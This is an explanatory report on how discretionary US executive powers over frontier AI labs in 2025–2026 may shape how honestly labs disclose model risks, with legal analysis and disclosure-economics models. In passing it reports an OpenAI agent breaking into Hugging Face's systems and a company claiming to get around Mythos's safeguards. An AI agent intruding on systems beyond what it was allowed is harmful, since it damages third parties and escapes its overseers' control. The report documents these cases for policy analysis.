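# Discretionary executive power over AI labs and its effect on honest risk communication

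## What AI labs say about risk, and why officials' power over them could matter

Risk communication is what AI labs, the companies that build AI models, tell the public, officials, customers and researchers about the dangers of those models. Labs publish test results, report accidents, testify before legislatures and write essays about what could go wrong. Their most consequential warnings concern frontier models, general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in building them.

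In the United States, some of the officials who read AI labs' warnings about risk can also delay a model, restrict who may use it, or bar its maker from public contracts. Much of this power is discretionary, meaning that officials use it according to their own judgment, with few published criteria, deadlines or reviews to limit them. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, Adam Conner argues that the president now in effect decides what standards a frontier model must meet and when the public may have it. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects to the secrecy and the room for favoritism.

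That arrangement could affect how candid labs are. A lab that reports an alarming test result gives officials a reason to delay its product, and a lab that publicly criticizes those officials risks annoying them before they decide on its next release. Labs may speak candidly anyway, and whether they actually say less, or say something different, is an empirical question.

### Why labs often know first

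A lab's staff are the first to test a model and see it fail, and they may use it in their own work well before release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human direction. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, that announcement led the White House to consider government review of models before release, for the first time under this administration. The administration had earlier given up its own source of information about models when Trump's January 2025 reset of AI policy discarded a Biden-era plan for the Commerce Department to collect labs' red-team results, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Those results come from testers who deliberately try to make a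 model misbehave.

Federal officials run some tests themselves through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. A lab's knowledge advantage also shrinks once a model is in use, because customers and rivals find flaws the lab missed, and the lab may not be able to see what its customers are doing. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, records that Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses its Claude model.

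Labs had reasons to hold back information about risk long before the present disputes. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A California Assembly analysis quotes the signatories as saying that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know and have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. A lab may therefore play down a danger simply to sell a product, and anyone who blames officials for an understated warning has to rule out that explanation.

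Several groups rely on what the labs say about their models. Officials use this information to decide where a model is safe to deploy. In emails to the Pentagon in the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, citing the company's knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Customers need to know what a product will and won't do. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Outside researchers use published results to decide what to test next. The public can't run the tests, so it has to judge both the labs and their regulators largely from what others disclose.

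### The channels, required and voluntary

No general federal statute makes labs disclose the dangers of their models, but laws in three states partly do. California's SB 53 already applies. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois rules on safety frameworks and outside audits do not apply until 2028. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

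| Channel | Main audience | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| System card: the document a lab publishes with a model, covering its capabilities, safety tests and known failures | Public, customers, researchers | Some contents mandatory under state law, the rest voluntary |
| Safety framework: how the lab identifies and manages catastrophic risks | Public, researchers | Mandatory for large developers in California |
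| Incident report | State officials | Mandatory |
| Summary of risks from the lab's internal use of a model | California officials | Mandatory for large developers |
| Testing by CAISI before release | Federal officials | Voluntary agreement |
| Executives' essays, interviews and statements | Public, officials | Voluntary |
| Testimony | Legislators | Usually voluntary |
| Lobbying | Legislators, officials | Voluntary |
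| Court filings | Judges, then the public | Follow from a lawsuit |

The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, such as its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish all of this in a system card. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will get only an anonymized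 yearly summary, starting in 2027. Illinois has the strongest verification requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the state's rule that leading labs submit their safety commitments to annual independent audits, a provision that New York's legislators first passed and then dropped after heavy industry influence.

These duties cover only a narrow range of dangers. California defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Warnings from a lab about the military's use of its model, or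 about surveillance by federal agencies, are therefore mostly voluntary. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about these two subjects.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could cover an interview or a blog post. However, late amendments, listed in a California Assembly analysis of the bill, exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A lab could comply with the law and still choose the milder of two defensible descriptions. It may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

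Labs make much of their argument about what the risks mean through the voluntary channels. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay that dealt in part with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, followed by a newspaper interview and then a statement refusing the Pentagon's terms. Another Amodei essay, on June 10, both warned of four kinds of risk and lobbied for mandatory outside testing of models for them. Litigation can also inform the public. Company declarations in the Pentagon case put details of how Claude's safeguards work, and of their limits, into the court record. Labs have also made promises outside the United States, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, a voluntary pledge with 20 company signatories, according to CSIS.

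### What counts as honest

From here on, "honest risk communication" means risk communication that is accurate, complete enough not to mislead, and independent of who holds office.

The first two have a long history in public health and environmental work. In *The EPA's Seven Cardinal Rules of Risk Communication*, Covello adapts guidance that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in 1988 and tells communicators, "Do not minimize or exaggerate the level of risk." Under these rules, they should also disclose early, state how reliable the information is, label worst-case estimates as such, and lean toward sharing more when in doubt. Completeness in this sense doesn't require a lab to publish instructions for an attack. A system card can withhold those details and still show readers how serious the problem is and that something has been left out.

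This subject calls for an additional criterion, independence. A lab's account of risk is independent if, given the same evidence, the lab would have described the danger in the same way to a different administration, or to this one if relations had been warmer. Tone and format may vary, since Covello's rules recommend fitting a message to its audience, but the size of the danger, the confidence behind the estimate and the list of known failures should not. A lab may still take part in politics, including by praising or attacking a policy, as long as it doesn't change its account of the risk for political reasons.

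Exaggeration fails these tests just as understatement does. A lab might inflate a danger to advertise how powerful its product is, or to win rules that burden its competitors. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, accused Amodei of "ridiculous fear mongering" after the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Settling that accusation would mean checking particular claims against test results. Because warnings can be exaggerated, we can't measure a lab's honesty by counting its warnings and assuming that more is better.

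### Three suspected effects

Critics of discretionary power tend to run several worries together. They can be true or false separately, and they call for different evidence.

Labs may describe a smaller danger than they would, given the same test results, if officials had less power over them. The best evidence would be a pair of documents, such as an internal assessment and the published system card, with an alarming finding toned down in the second and some trace of the reason. Wording that grew milder over several releases while the results got no better would be weaker evidence. Evidence against the claim would include warnings that keep pace with the results or grow sharper after a penalty, and outside testers finding roughly what the lab reported.

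Avoiding public disagreement is a separate issue, because a lab can publish a frank system card and still keep quiet about a policy it thinks is dangerous. If a lab objected in private but not in public, or if several critics went quiet soon after officials punished one of them, that would be evidence that labs avoid public disagreement. Continued open criticism from labs with decisions pending before the same officials would be evidence against it. In the Pentagon case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among experts. Their testimony is informed, but it describes a danger and doesn't document that anyone stayed silent. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a lab may say nothing because it agrees, and one outspoken company doesn't prove that the others feel free to speak.

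The last suspicion is that labs adjust their disclosures to agree, or appear to agree, with the government of the day. A lab might write more about the hazards an administration likes to discuss and less about others, without reducing the total amount of warning. A change of vocabulary would be weak evidence of this, because governments changed theirs too. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and its British counterpart became the AI Security Institute. Stronger evidence would be a lab dropping a whole category of risk with no finding that the danger had shrunk, or giving federal and state officials different accounts of the same model. Risk categories, thresholds and findings that stayed the same through a change of government, or a falling-out with one, would count against the suspicion. State law now fixes some of those categories, so any drift should appear first in what labs disclose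 voluntarily.

### Four legal terms

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold or weaken lawful speech because they fear a penalty. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) explains that the possibility of bad consequences may be enough to make people censor themselves, even without actual punishment.

In jawboning, officials pressure a private party informally, through requests or threats, instead of taking formal legal action. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, writes that much of it has always been considered constitutional because criticizing and persuading are part of an official's job.

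A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before it happens. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the US Supreme Court applies a strong presumption against such restraints.

Retaliation is an adverse government act taken because of someone's protected speech. In the Pentagon case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California asked whether Anthropic's speech was protected, whether the government's acts would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", and whether the speech was a substantial motive for those acts. The second question is about a hypothetical person, so a company can win a retaliation case without having held back its own speech.

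### Timeline, 2025–2026

The dates come from the sources above and, for the appeal, from Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

- January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI safety.
- September 29, 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- February 27, 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declares the company a supply chain risk.
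- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts its release.
- June 2, 2026: The administration publishes an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for federal access to models before release.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both models for all customers.
- June 26, 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request.
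- Early August 2026: The administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework and does not publish it.
- August 27, 2026: A federal judge in San Francisco rules that the administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.
- September 25, 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel Pentagon designation, 2–1, and rejects Anthropic's retaliation claim.

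## The powers the US executive holds over a model's release

Since early 2026, federal officials have used six kinds of power over AI labs. Two, supply chain risk designations and export-control directives, are based on statutes and bind the companies that receive them. The other four are a voluntary review before release, requests to limit a launch, a say over which partners get early access, and requests to keep models from British testers. Labs can legally refuse these, but if one does, officials can use a binding power instead, as one official says they did with Anthropic in June 2026.

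### Supply chain risk designations

Congress let the executive exclude suppliers to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of sensitive government systems. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the military, defines the danger as an adversary subverting such a system. The defense secretary must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify congressional committees. The secretary may also withhold the reasons, which restricts court review. Section 4713 of title 41, which covers federal agencies generally, entitles the supplier to notice and 30 days to respond, unless the agency finds an urgent national security need to act first. The supplier can then petition a federal appeals court in Washington.

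A designation doesn't stop a lab from selling to the public, but it affects more than the government's own purchases. The Pentagon ordered companies that work with the military to remove Anthropic's software from that work, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Other federal agencies could still do business with Anthropic during the litigation. Officials' discretion lies mainly in deciding whether a supplier is a risk, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon used it to retaliate against Anthropic.

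### Export-control directives

An export-control directive can take a model off the market. US export rules mostly cover shipments abroad, but they also count giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology as an export. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a license before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that violations would bring financial and civil penalties. An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards. The official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

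*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, records that the stated justification referred to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress exempted decisions under the act from most federal requirements for public notice and comment and from the usual route to court review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

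The official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which might happen within weeks but had no deadline. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Mythos was back in limited use by June 29, after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that no one knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough.

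### The review in the June 2 order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump's executive order of June 2, gave officials 60 days to design a review for the most capable models. Officials first run classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

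Trump had nearly signed an earlier version in May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, after Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks phoned the president. Sacks reportedly relayed industry fears that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, in which companies need official permission in practice even though no law requires it. That draft had a 90-day window, and cutting it to 30 days helped win over the industry.

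The 30-day limit doesn't cap how long a model can be kept from the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the period ends when a model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners-only stage can last, so a developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

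The order contains a disclaimer in section 3(c), which reads, "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two such models. The legal text allows both, though critics see a plain contradiction. The disclaimer limits only the section that sets up the review, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, including export law. Section 5 also denies everyone any enforceable right under the order, so a lab that believed officials had made the voluntary review compulsory couldn't sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

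### The GPT-5.6 launch

Two weeks after the directive against Anthropic, the executive used this power informally with OpenAI. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick spoke with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman on June 24 because he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

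On June 26 OpenAI announced a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", which it said was at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", but news reports described a larger government role. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the preview went to around 20 companies that the government had approved, and OpenAI hadn't expected that officials would have to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) also reported that customers needed government clearance first.

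OpenAI complied and objected in the same announcement. It said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. It accepted the limits as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". On X, Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

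The announcement also gave a technical reason for "a phased release", which was that benchmarks can't capture every way people may use a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, had not crossed OpenAI's own "Cyber Critical" threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. Both explanations for the phased release may be true, but someone who read only the technical one would think the decision reflected OpenAI's own judgment of the danger, when Altman's post shows that the company had meant to launch openly.

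The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official rejected that description, saying in a statement carried by Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI itself had said that it received a green light from US government leadership, according to Fortune (2026). Altman told CNBC that OpenAI made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

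The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI held back a finished product for about two weeks, at some commercial cost and against its stated preference, until officials were satisfied.

### A say over early access

Early access matters commercially because the first partners are often large customers. It also affects what the world learns about a model, since those partners are among the first outsiders to find its flaws. Before the June order, the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials cited security and a shortage of computing capacity.

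The order then had developers and the government choose partners together, and in July officials reportedly went further. CNBC reported that a new program called Gold Eagle would create a central government body with authority to decide which partners get new models. Companies would need the body's approval before bringing a partner into a launch, according to a summary by Quartz (2026). This requirement would apply to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the programs through which the labs had chosen partners themselves. The White House says participation is voluntary, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that CNBC's sources disagree.

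The administration has published no criteria for these choices. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the administration had not revealed how, or on what grounds, it would vet organizations for access to Mythos. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee an advanced model before an election and denying it to the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it.

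### Requests to hold models back from British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading labs' models before release, by voluntary agreement, since the government set it up in 2023. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and that the policy applied to "every new frontier model". Anthropic appears to have complied, since it did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it described as available only to a set of US organizations.

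A short delay for defensive work is easy to justify. It becomes more serious if it lasts past a model's release, because the institute is one of the few bodies able to check what a lab says about its own model. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the June order took effect. If neither tester publishes, the public would have to rely more on the labs' system cards.

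### The six powers compared

| Power | Legal basis | Who decides | Trigger and standard | Notice and time limits | Court review | Where the discretion lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk designation | Two procurement statutes | Defense secretary or another agency head | Risk that someone will subvert government systems | 30 days to respond under title 41, with an urgency exception; no fixed end | Available, with limits | Judging that a supplier is a risk |
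| Export-control directive | Export Control Reform Act | Commerce secretary | National security; no published test for AI models | Immediate effect; no fixed end | Very narrow | Choosing the model and the terms for lifting the order |
| Review before release | Executive order, citing no statute | NSA director decides which models it covers | Classified cyber benchmarks | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Order creates no enforceable rights | Setting the threshold; length of the partners-only stage |
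| Request to limit a launch | None cited | White House offices, with the commerce secretary | Strong cyber capability; no published standard | None | No formal order to challenge | Whether to ask, and when to be satisfied |
| Say over early access | Executive order, as voluntary cooperation | White House; reportedly a new central body | No published criteria | None | No formal order to challenge | Which partners to accept |
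| Request to withhold from British testers | None cited | Office of the National Cyber Director | Any new frontier model, according to an official | Until US testing ends; no published deadline | No formal order to challenge | When US testing is finished |

A company could still argue in court that an informal request was really a threat, but it would have to prove the threat first.

### The unpublished framework

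The June order left most of the review's practical details to a framework that officials had to finish by early August. They met the deadline and kept the document private. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified even though the framework itself is not.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended White House meetings on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who used it. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge. The administration encouraged companies to submit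 models close to their final form.

The companies at the meeting could not photograph or scan the document. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting reported that participants were essentially relying on memory and still didn't know exactly how to engage the government or who would review their models. One source described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The final text also lacked a process for telling the public about incidents that models cause before release, although an OpenAI agent had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

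This secrecy makes it harder for a lab to plan a candid disclosure. A lab that doesn't know the threshold can't tell which test result will delay its model, so it may treat every alarming result as a possible cause of delay. If officials hold a model back, outsiders can't check whether they applied the same standard to its competitors. Writing for Cato, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that secrecy also undermines trust in approvals, because the public can't distinguish a sound model from one whose maker has good connections. Londoño accepts that officials should keep secret anything that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

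Companies left out of the process object on commercial grounds. Nolan (2026) reports critics' warnings that Washington may be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked for the framework to be published.

The framework was still private on September 10, according to CBS News. It was still private on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public didn't know about it. It doesn't appear to have been released by early December.

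### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system. It argues that the steps mattered in combination, because once Commerce had forced Anthropic's models off the market, every later request carried an implicit threat that OpenAI could not have missed. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the result a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported her view for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

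Cato, which opposes formal licensing of AI, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political side. It calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than an open one. The Food and Drug Administration must at least tie its decisions to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over a directive that Cato says rested on verbal evidence and no expert report. Even Sacks, who had helped keep the June order voluntary, warned after the restrictions on both labs that the country was departing from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

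Defenders of these powers point first to the hacking ability of models like Mythos, which the administration feared military intelligence users in China and Russia could misuse. A public release is also hard to undo, so officials who learn of a serious flaw may have days to act, while Congress may need years to pass a law. Some of the evidence will be classified, and publishing exact thresholds could show attackers where a model is strongest. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the benefits of early government access outweigh its drawbacks, and they argued before the order that without a settled process, an emergency would produce a rushed and excessive response. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credits the order with starting to build a benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous.

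These arguments support a power to delay some models quickly, and the Center for American Progress itself allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules. The government could keep its test results secret and still publish who decides, how long a review may last and how a company can appeal. The need to act quickly can justify delaying a full explanation, but it is a weak reason for giving none months later. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico, according to PYMNTS, that poor preparation was to blame for an "almost vibes-based system" of approval.

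"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June and July 2026, because neither could sell its model freely until officials relented. The phrase fits the wider industry less well, because the framework leaves out open models and probably many less advanced closed ones, and a company that ignores a request breaks no law unless a binding order follows.

### Which powers officials have used selectively

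Selective use means that the executive applies a power to one company and not to others in a similar position. The two binding powers raise the most suspicion of selective use, because Anthropic is the only leading US lab known to have received either a supply chain risk designation or an export-control directive over its models.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was in a similar position in June. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with an earlier Mythos version on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, yet OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order with penalties. That looks like unequal treatment of similar models. But the administration said that Anthropic's model had a reported jailbreak and that the company had declined to pause, while OpenAI had cooperated from the start. The difference could therefore reflect how each lab responded to officials rather than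 its public criticism of them. Axios took the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as a sign that Anthropic was no longer being singled out.

Officials have applied the informal powers more evenly, at least between these two companies. Both had to limit a launch, both reportedly need approval for their partners, and both received the request about British testers. The review does exempt open models, but that is a general rule that doesn't depend on a company's politics.

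Officials have the most room to treat labs differently when choosing partners and setting the length of a review. They could approve one lab's customers in days and leave a rival's waiting for weeks, without issuing an order or giving a reason. No public evidence shows that they have done so, but such favoritism would be hard to detect because the criteria and most of the decisions are private.

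## How an official's discretion can change what a lab chooses to disclose

When officials keep their criteria private, a lab that finds a serious danger in its own model can only guess what penalty a warning would bring. If the likely penalty outweighs its reasons for publishing, the lab is better off keeping quiet, even if no official asks for silence or wants it.

### The lab's calculation

Suppose a lab has found a danger and can either publish a warning or say nothing. Publishing brings a benefit, B, net of any lost sales. Customers and researchers may trust the lab more, outsiders can protect themselves, and staff who care about safety are more likely to stay. Publishing also raises the chance that officials will impose a sanction, such as a delay or a ban from public contracts. If q is the added chance and L is the loss from the sanction, the lab's expected loss from publishing is q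 × L.

Silence has a cost too. With a chance s that someone discovers the concealment, and a cost H to the lab if they do, silence costs s × H on average. A lab that cares only about its average outcome publishes if

B + sH > qL

Suppose, for illustration, that B is $50 million and L is $2 billion, and assume for now that nobody would discover the concealment, so sH is zero. Two labs have the same finding and would gain the same benefit from publishing it. The first is on good terms with officials and thinks a warning would raise its chance of a sanction by 0.5 percentage points. The expected cost is $10 million, so it publishes. Officials dislike the second lab, which puts the increase at 5 points, for an expected cost of $100 million. Any increase above 2.5 points makes silence the better choice, so the second lab stays silent even though it sees a 95% chance that a warning would make no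 difference to whether it is sanctioned.

If the disfavored lab has a 10% chance of being caught when it stays silent, and being caught costs $1 billion, silence costs it $100 million on average. That raises the left side of the inequality to $150 million, so the lab publishes. The break-even value of q is now 7.5%.

Because q is an *added* chance, hostility from officials doesn't always make labs cautious. A lab that expects a sanction whatever it publishes has a q near zero and little reason to soften its disclosures. The labs with the most reason to be careful are those whose standing is undecided, such as labs with a release under review.

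Even when q is zero, a lab may stay silent for commercial reasons, such as lost sales or competition. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab whose warning hints to a competitor that the lab has made progress, which may prompt the competitor to speed up its research. Labs with the most valuable leads lose most from this, so they withhold true warnings more often. A leading lab's silence could therefore reflect fear of rivals rather than officials.

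### What readers lose

Suppose that 30% of 1,000 models have a serious danger and that labs never issue warnings about harmless models. The table compares a period when labs disclose 90% of dangers with one when they disclose 40%. These figures are also illustrative.

| | Labs disclose 90% | Labs disclose 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with a warning | 270 | 120 |
| Dangerous models without a warning | 30 | 180 |
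| Harmless models, none with a warning | 700 | 700 |
| Chance that a model without a warning is dangerous | 30 ÷ 730 = 4.1% | 180 ÷ 880 = 20.5% |

A reader who doesn't know that labs are disclosing less will still put the chance that a model without a warning is dangerous at 4.1%, a fifth of the true figure. That reader would expect about 36 of the 880 models without warnings to be dangerous, when 180 are.

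Counting warnings can make the mistake worse, because the reader may take a drop in disclosure for an improvement in safety. Suppose the reader sees warnings drop from 270 to 120 and still believes that labs disclose 90% of dangers. Since 120 is 90% of about 133, the reader concludes that only 133 models are dangerous and that labs have failed to flag 13 of them. The reader's estimate of the chance that an unflagged model is dangerous falls to 1.5%, while the real chance has risen to 20.5%.

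Readers who know the true disclosure rate avoid this error, but they still can't tell which 180 models are dangerous, so they also suspect the makers of the 700 harmless ones. Selective use of official power makes this harder. If favored labs disclose 90% of dangers and disfavored labs 40%, readers need to know each lab's standing with officials before they can interpret its silence. A reader who combines equal numbers of models from both groups would estimate a 13% chance that an unflagged model is dangerous, which is far too high for the favored labs and too low for the others.

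### Why silence should give a lab away

In the simplest economic theory of disclosure, none of this concealment would work. Grossman explains why with an example about boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). Each box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The label can be vague but not false. If it reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

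Suppose every lab has run the same safety test and can prove its score. The lab with the best score publishes it, which lowers the audience's opinion of the labs that haven't published. The next-best lab then gains by publishing too, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the lab with the worst score has nothing to gain from publishing.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for what it calls a persuasion game, and mentions a regulated firm and its regulator as possible players. A firm can always reveal everything, so it will never choose a report that leaves the regulator with a lower opinion of it than the full facts would. If some firms also left the regulator with a higher opinion than they deserved, the regulator would be too optimistic on average, which can't happen if it reasons correctly. The regulator's best policy is "extreme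 skepticism", which means assuming that a firm withholds information only when it is very unfavorable.

If officials treated AI labs this way, q would be negative for nearly every lab, because officials would respond more harshly to silence than to a frank warning. A lab has a reason to hide a danger from officials only if they give silent labs some benefit of the doubt.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Grossman's buyers can check claims for free and know that the seller is informed. Milgrom's buyer must be able to detect that the seller is withholding something. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, and finds that the seller may then report only the most favorable ones. The reader of a long system card is in a similar position. A lab could publish every result and still devote most of the summary to the reassuring ones.

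### Innocent reasons for silence

Unraveling stops when silence has a plausible innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. A later draft, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015), describes the mechanism that came out of this work. Sometimes a seller has learned nothing and can't prove it. Buyers can't tell that seller from one who is hiding bad news, so a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

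A small example shows how far this protects a lab. Suppose safety scores run from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the audience thinks there is an even chance that a given lab ran the test. Labs that score above about 41 will publish. Labs that score lower will stay silent, and the audience can't tell them apart from labs that never tested. The untested models average 50 and the hidden results average about 21. The weighted average of the two groups is about 41, which is the score the audience assumes for any silent lab, so a lab that scored exactly at the cutoff neither gains nor loses by publishing. If the audience is 90% sure that the lab ran the test, the cutoff drops to about 24. Labs therefore find it harder to withhold poor results when the audience knows which tests they have run.

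Discretionary power supplies another innocent explanation for silence. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) generalize Dye's idea by letting the cost of disclosure vary between senders, with only the sender knowing its size. Trouble with regulators is one of the costs they include. The expected sanction qL is a cost of this kind, because it depends on dealings between a lab and officials that the public can't see. A silent lab might have a terrible result, or it might have a moderate one and a hostile official in the Commerce Department. The second possibility makes silence less damning, which benefits labs with terrible results.

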